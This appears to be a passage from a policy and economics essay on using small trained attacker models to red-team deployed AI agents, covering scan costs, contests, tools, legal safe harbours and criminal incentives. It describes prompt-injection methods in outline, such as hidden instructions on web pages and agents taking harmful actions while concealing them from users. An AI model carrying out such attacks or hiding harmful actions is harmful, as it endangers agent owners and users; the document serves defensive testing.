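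Several small attackers could find more faults than one if they used different methods. Suppose there are twelve faults and each of three attackers finds four. Together they find between four and twelve, or about 8.4 on average if their finds are independent. Training the same attacker three times would probably find fewer. Tava's first three runs differed only in their random seeds, and the same method was the most common in all three by the end. It would be better to start from different base models, train against different targets, or reward each attacker for finding what the others miss. For example, Slingshot's tendency to write short commands would matter less if another attacker in the group specialised in long conversations.

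To compare the options, researchers could give each one the same budget, pool the successes and use repairs to work out which attacks exploit the same fault. The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose one attacker finds ten faults and another finds eight, with four in common. The second attacker found 40% of the first one's faults. If it also found 40% of all the faults, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The two attackers together found 14, so six remain. This estimate is too low if both attackers tend to find the same easy faults, which is likely when they share a base model and a training method.

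## What small attackers cost and who can use them to test deployed agents

Running several small attackers to cover more faults only makes sense if each one is cheap. Lanyado and Cohen, who built AgentBreaker at NVIDIA, estimate that scanning one agent costs an average of about $0.69 with a frontier model as the attacker and about $0.007 with an open model of 30 billion parameters. They calculate that scanning all 150,000 agents that the research firm Gartner expects an average Fortune 500 company to run by 2028 would cost about $103,500 once with the frontier attacker and $1,050 with the small one.

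The figure of 150,000 agents is the least reliable of these numbers. Gartner counted fewer than 15 agents per company in 2025, and many of the 150,000 would be near-copies that don't need separate scans. The hundredfold saving may also be slightly too high for AgentBreaker, the trained attacker. Lanyado and Cohen put its running cost at 1.4 times that of the untrained model, and the frontier models' at 75 to 125 times. If both multiples are relative to the untrained model, the frontier models cost 54 to 89 times as much to run as AgentBreaker.

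### The target and the judge cost money too

A cheap attacker reduces only the attacker's share of a scan's cost. The target still has to read each attack, call its tools and reply, and the judge has to read the result. The $0.007 can't include much of that cost unless the targets and the judge ran on very cheap models.

If the target and judge together cost t per scan, the saving factor is (0.69 + t) / (0.007 + t), which falls quickly as t rises.

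| Target and judge, per scan | Total with frontier attacker | Total with small attacker | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.69 | $0.007 | 99 |
| $0.01 | $0.70 | $0.017 | 41 |
| $0.05 | $0.74 | $0.057 | 13 |
| $0.20 | $0.89 | $0.207 | 4.3 |
| $1.00 | $1.69 | $1.007 | 1.7 |

At $0.20, the pass over 150,000 agents costs either $133,500 or $31,050. The company still saves about $102,000 by choosing the cheaper option, but its bill is 30 times what it would expect from the headline figure.

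The attacker's share of real budgets varies a lot. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes prompt injections and builds a library of strategies that worked. Building the library cost about $147 at list prices: $115 for the attacker, $12 for two helpers that manage the library and $20 for the targets. An attacker a hundred times cheaper would have cut the total to about $33, again roughly a fourfold saving.

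*AutoRISE* (2026) uses an agent to develop jailbreak strategies. Two runs cost $115.85 in total, and judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending because three judges scored every attempt. The model that generated the attacks cost so little that a cheaper one would have saved almost nothing. A tester could save more by using fewer or cheaper judges, but would then have to check more of the results by hand.

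The target's share of the cost depends on which agent the company runs. *T-MAP* (2026), which evolves attacks on agents with tools, reports target costs from $1.47 for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to $20.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's tools also affect the cost. With GPT-5-mini as the target, most set-ups with one tool server cost under $5 in total, but one that gave the agent a file system cost $13.67 because the tool descriptions were longer and the agent took more steps.

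A small attacker is also cheap only while its hardware is busy. *AgenticRed* (2026), which searches for better designs of red-teaming systems, puts the cost of one five-day run at $500 to $1,000. Nearly all of that paid for hosting models on three GPUs, and calls to GPT-5 cost only about $10. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, it has to complete about 430 scans an hour to bring the price down to 0.7 cents per scan. At the same rental rate, a company that reserves the GPU all day for 100 scans pays $0.72 for each, slightly more than the frontier attacker costs. The company would pay less per scan if it saved up its scans and ran them in one batch.

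The money saved can buy more attempts. CyberScoop reports that in tests by the security firm XBOW, cheaper models could overtake frontier models by running repeatedly on the same challenge, an approach that hadn't worked six months earlier. But each extra attempt needs another response from the target. If the target and judge together cost $0.20 per scan, $890 buys 1,000 scans with the frontier attacker and only 4,300 with the small one.

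### When training pays for itself

The number of scans needed to recover the cost of training is that cost divided by the saving per scan. Recovering $10,000 takes $10,000 / ($0.69 − $0.007), or about 14,600 scans. The cost of the target and judge cancels out because it is the same with either attacker.

A company with 150,000 agents would recover the $10,000 by the time it had scanned a tenth of them once. A company that scans 50 agents every week runs 2,600 scans a year and would need more than five years, by which time it would probably have replaced all of those agents. That company would do better to pay for a frontier attacker or use a small one that somebody else has trained.

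Computing power is a small part of the cost. AgentBreaker's fine-tuning took less than an hour on one server, which comes to under $24 for eight GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour. *AutoPI* estimates that the attacker in *Climbing the Hill* needs 78 GPU-hours, or $234 at the same price, which a tester would recover after about 340 scans. Most of a $10,000 budget would pay staff to build the simulated targets, correct the judge and check the results.

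RL also needs many responses from the target. According to Wang and colleagues, 10,000 queries to GPT-5 can cost more than $100. At that price, the 15,000 training queries that Yin and colleagues used for PISmith would cost at least $150, and the 30,000 for RL-Hammer would cost at least $300.

Most of those queries were for a single reply, and an agent that takes several steps costs more to run. PIMiner's training allowed at most ten attempts on each of 160 cases, so the $20 spent on querying target models works out to at least 1.25 cents per agent run, averaged over four models of very different prices. If each stage of *Climbing the Hill* used PISmith's original settings, it made 15 attempts at each of 180 cases in each of ten passes, or 27,000 agent runs. At 1.25 cents per run, that is about $340 per stage and about $1,000 for all three. Expensive targets would raise the total considerably.

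A company may not need to train an attacker model. *AutoPI* reports that its own method, which needs no training, uses 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, while three rivals use 2.9 to 14.5 when training is included. When attacks on one Qwen model were given equal compute, a version of the method came second only to the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*. *AutoDojo* (2026) trained PISmith and RL-Hammer with their full published budgets, which made both stronger against nearly every defence it tested. Its own attack, which needs no trained attacker, still did best against eight of the defences.

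PIMiner, which pairs a frontier model with written notes, had mixed results against PISmith's trained 4-billion-parameter attacker. With ten attempts per case, PIMiner led by 53% to 38% on GPT-5-nano, trailed by 63% to 81% on GPT-4.1-nano and was about level on GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues tested it on only 30 cases, so even the larger gaps are uncertain. PIMiner's library needs training only once, while PISmith needs a new attacker for each target. All three of these comparisons come from the developers of the untrained methods, who had a reason to favor them. Still, a tester with a few hundred scans to run should probably try an untrained method first.

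### Contests and free tools

Prizes are another way to pay for attacks. The contest that CAISI helped to analyse ran for three weeks on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan and offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

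The prize money comes to about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.63 per success. These figures are low mainly because the participants gave so much of their time, averaging 585 attempts each. The figures also exclude the cost of the platform and the models.

It is hard to compare these people fairly with an automated attacker. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts, but they could read an agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and 12.8% of submitted attempts succeeded. Wang and colleagues compare PIMiner's 28.6% first-attempt success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an average of 1.0% for the human testers. The human figure includes every exploratory attempt, while PIMiner started with a library of strategies from earlier practice, some of it against the same model.

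CAISI reports that the contest's attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so a tester with little money should collect attacks on robust models first. The number of successful attacks also kept rising in proportion to attempts until the contest ended, so participants had evidently not run out of attacks that worked. However, many of the later attacks may have been reworded versions of earlier ones, since the researchers removed only exact duplicates.

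Gray Swan relaunched its Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models. In 2024 the best performer was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at talking models out of their rules. But attacking an agent usually means setting up web pages, files or posts for it to read, which takes more technical skill. Because human attacks are becoming scarcer and automated ones cheaper, it makes sense to use people to look for new methods and small attackers to repeat the known ones on every new version.

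Free software can run those repeated tests. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools, including NVIDIA's garak, which scans models for jailbreaks and leaks, and Microsoft's PyRIT, which lets a security team script long conversations. Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, is free for up to 10,000 probes a month. Testers still have to pay for the model calls. Of the six commercial platforms on the list, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, with paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. Agent Security Index compares licences and features but has not yet tested which tool finds the most failures.

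### Companies testing their own agents

The company that owns an agent is in the best position to test it with a small attacker. It can authorise the tests, build a copy of the agent with harmless data, watch every tool call and make as many attempts as it can pay for. If the attacker runs locally, the company can use it after every update without refusals and keep its records in-house. Lanyado and Cohen chose a small model partly because many organisations won't send details of their agents to a third party.

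SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how investigators at the AI company Hugging Face first tried to analyse an attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests because these contained real attack commands, so the investigators switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. GLM 5.2 isn't a small specialist, but it met the same need for a model that nobody outside could block.

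The test isn't fully private, though, if the company's agent runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, because every attack passes through that provider's servers as part of the agent's input. The provider's terms still apply, and its filters may mistake a large test for abuse, so the company should arrange the test with the provider before sending 27,000 attacks.

A deployer can't retrain a closed model when the attacker finds a failure. It can take away a tool, limit what the agent may read, ask the user to confirm risky actions or switch to another model, and then scan again. These measures can work well, but they need staff who understand the agent, and the 0.7-cent price of a scan doesn't include the cost of those staff.

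A small company would benefit most from an attacker it could download. Accounts of the AgentBreaker talk mention no release of its weights or training data, so others would apparently have to start from the open Nemotron model and build their own training set. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* is easier to get, since *AutoPI* describes it as released. It was trained on GitHub tasks and transfers unevenly to other work, so a dental clinic, for example, would want to try it on a few cases with known weaknesses before trusting a test that finds no failures.

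### Outside auditors and academics

A university group can now afford the attacker but may not be able to afford the target, as Yin and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the attacker on a flat-rate subscription can save money. Wang and colleagues ran PIMiner's attacker this way through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and paid only about $20 in extra charges. This works as long as the provider permits the use and the attacker model doesn't refuse.

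Permission is a bigger obstacle. Academics can test models through public interfaces, as Yin and colleagues did, within the providers' terms and with simulated tools and data. But a deployed agent belongs to someone else and has real customers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. An attacker model that runs locally has no provider account to close. The researcher could still lose their account with the target, though, and thousands of automated attempts will look much more like a criminal attack than ten made by hand.

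US law gives such researchers only partial protection. In October 2024 the government declined to exempt good-faith AI research from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. But Alger reported in Security Magazine that the government also found that some common research techniques don't violate the section, which gives researchers an argument if someone threatens to sue.

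The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques may still break Section 1201 or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In a typical case described in HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, a researcher banned from a platform may face legal liability for continuing the work through a new account or a proxy server. The Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

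In the meantime, companies can themselves give testers permission. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard text for this called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) says it authorises good-faith testing and removes legal friction. According to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026), it extends a similar promise that HackerOne introduced in 2022 for ordinary security research.

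A promise of this kind protects a tester only from the company that makes it. It doesn't bind prosecutors. If a shop makes the promise for an agent that runs on another company's model, that company can still suspend the tester. An auditor should get written permission from both companies that states how many attempts are allowed.

### Public bodies

Government testers have better access than academics. OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute helpful-only models and unreleased versions of its safeguards for tests of biological misuse. The institute and CAISI also received the full data from the Gray Swan contest, including unpublished attacks on closed models. They could use these attacks to train their own small attackers and run them on every new model. This would be much cheaper than holding a contest each time, and both bodies could keep the weights private.

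They still need developers' cooperation to see inside closed models. They don't need it for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which CAISI has already found easier to hijack than leading US models. Neither body can test a significant share of the agents that ordinary companies deploy, so they can at most publish results and methods for those companies, or perhaps supply an attacker model.

### What criminals gain and what still stops them

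Criminals also benefit from an attacker model that never refuses and leaves no record with a provider. A lower cost per attack makes smaller thefts profitable. If 1% of attacks succeed and each costs $0.69 to write, the writing costs $69 per success, so stealing a $20 voucher loses money. At $0.007 per attack, the writing costs $0.70 per success, and the same theft is profitable. Criminals could therefore start attacking small, custom-built agents that nobody used to bother with.

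But writing attacks is only part of a criminal's cost, as it is of a tester's. Suppose a service closes an account after 20 failed attempts, a new account costs $5, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Each account then has about an 18% chance of producing a success before the service closes it. Including accounts, each success costs about $96 if attacks cost $0.69 each and $28 if they cost $0.007. Making attacks about 100 times cheaper therefore makes each success only 3.4 times cheaper. The service can raise both costs by closing accounts sooner, but a company testing its own agent doesn't face this limit on attempts.

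Account bans do little against indirect prompt injection, because a criminal who hides instructions on a public web page needs no account with the agent's owner. But without an account, the criminal loses most of the feedback, because they can't tell from the page which agents read it or what those agents did next.

Attackers can practise on a copy of a deployed agent. Wang and colleagues point out that many coding agents are open source, so an attacker can build a close imitation. Lanyado also said that major frontier assistants had described all their tools in reply to one polite question. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red practise on a simulated vending machine agent, and it then broke the real one. If the agent runs on a closed model, the model's provider might notice the practice, but nobody would notice it on an open-weight model.

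### Does cheap attacking favour defence or attack?

Defenders can attack an agent before outsiders do, with full logs and without being banned, and use what they find to strengthen it before release. For example, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-Red discovered attacks that pass off false statements as the model's own earlier reasoning. Their success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1, but Wallace and colleagues report a rate below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had trained its models on such attacks. The training didn't reduce the models' normal capabilities.

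An attacker needs to find only one failure. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. This is a big improvement, but even a much lower rate would be enough for a criminal who can try many times. A company also has to fix the failures it finds. If a small attacker finds 50 faults in a week and the company can fix ten, anyone with a similar attacker could still exploit the other 40.

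Whether cheap attacker models help defenders more than criminals probably depends on who owns the agent. Large developers should benefit more than criminals, because they can retrain their models on thousands of successful attacks. Cheap attacker models are likely to hurt companies that install an agent but don't test or update it. Those companies were already vulnerable, but attacking them may not have been worth the effort.

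### Publishing attackers or keeping them secret

Yin and colleagues argue that tests with weak attackers create a false sense of security, and they published their code. Other researchers can therefore check the results. AutoPI's developers did, and found that Yin's attacker barely beat a stock attack on Claude Haiku 5.5. Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red inside OpenAI so that criminals couldn't use its trained abilities, which means outsiders have to take most of OpenAI's results on trust.

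These seemingly opposed decisions may both be right, because withholding an attacker helps only to the extent that criminals would struggle to make their own. By the rough estimates above, someone with the published method could reproduce the small attacker for about $1,200 in GPU time and target queries, or a few thousand dollars if the targets are expensive. Keeping its weights secret would mainly stop people who lack the skill to run the training. Very few criminals, however, could afford a training run like GPT-Red's.

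The argument against releasing even a small attacker's weights is that they save criminals the hardest part of training one. A criminal who downloads the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* doesn't have to get past the cold start or find the right sequence of intermediate targets. But the weights also save honest testers that work, which small companies and academics are the least able to repeat.

Partial release is also possible. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment and 95 attacks that had succeeded on an open-weight Qwen model but failed on every closed model. They gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models and offered to run the full set of 2,679 selected attacks for researchers. Developers of small attackers could similarly publish the training code at once, offer to run the trained attacker on other people's agents, and release its weights after the developers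 of the targets have had a few months to train against it. The delay would not protect agents that still run on old models, so their owners would need a warning before the release.
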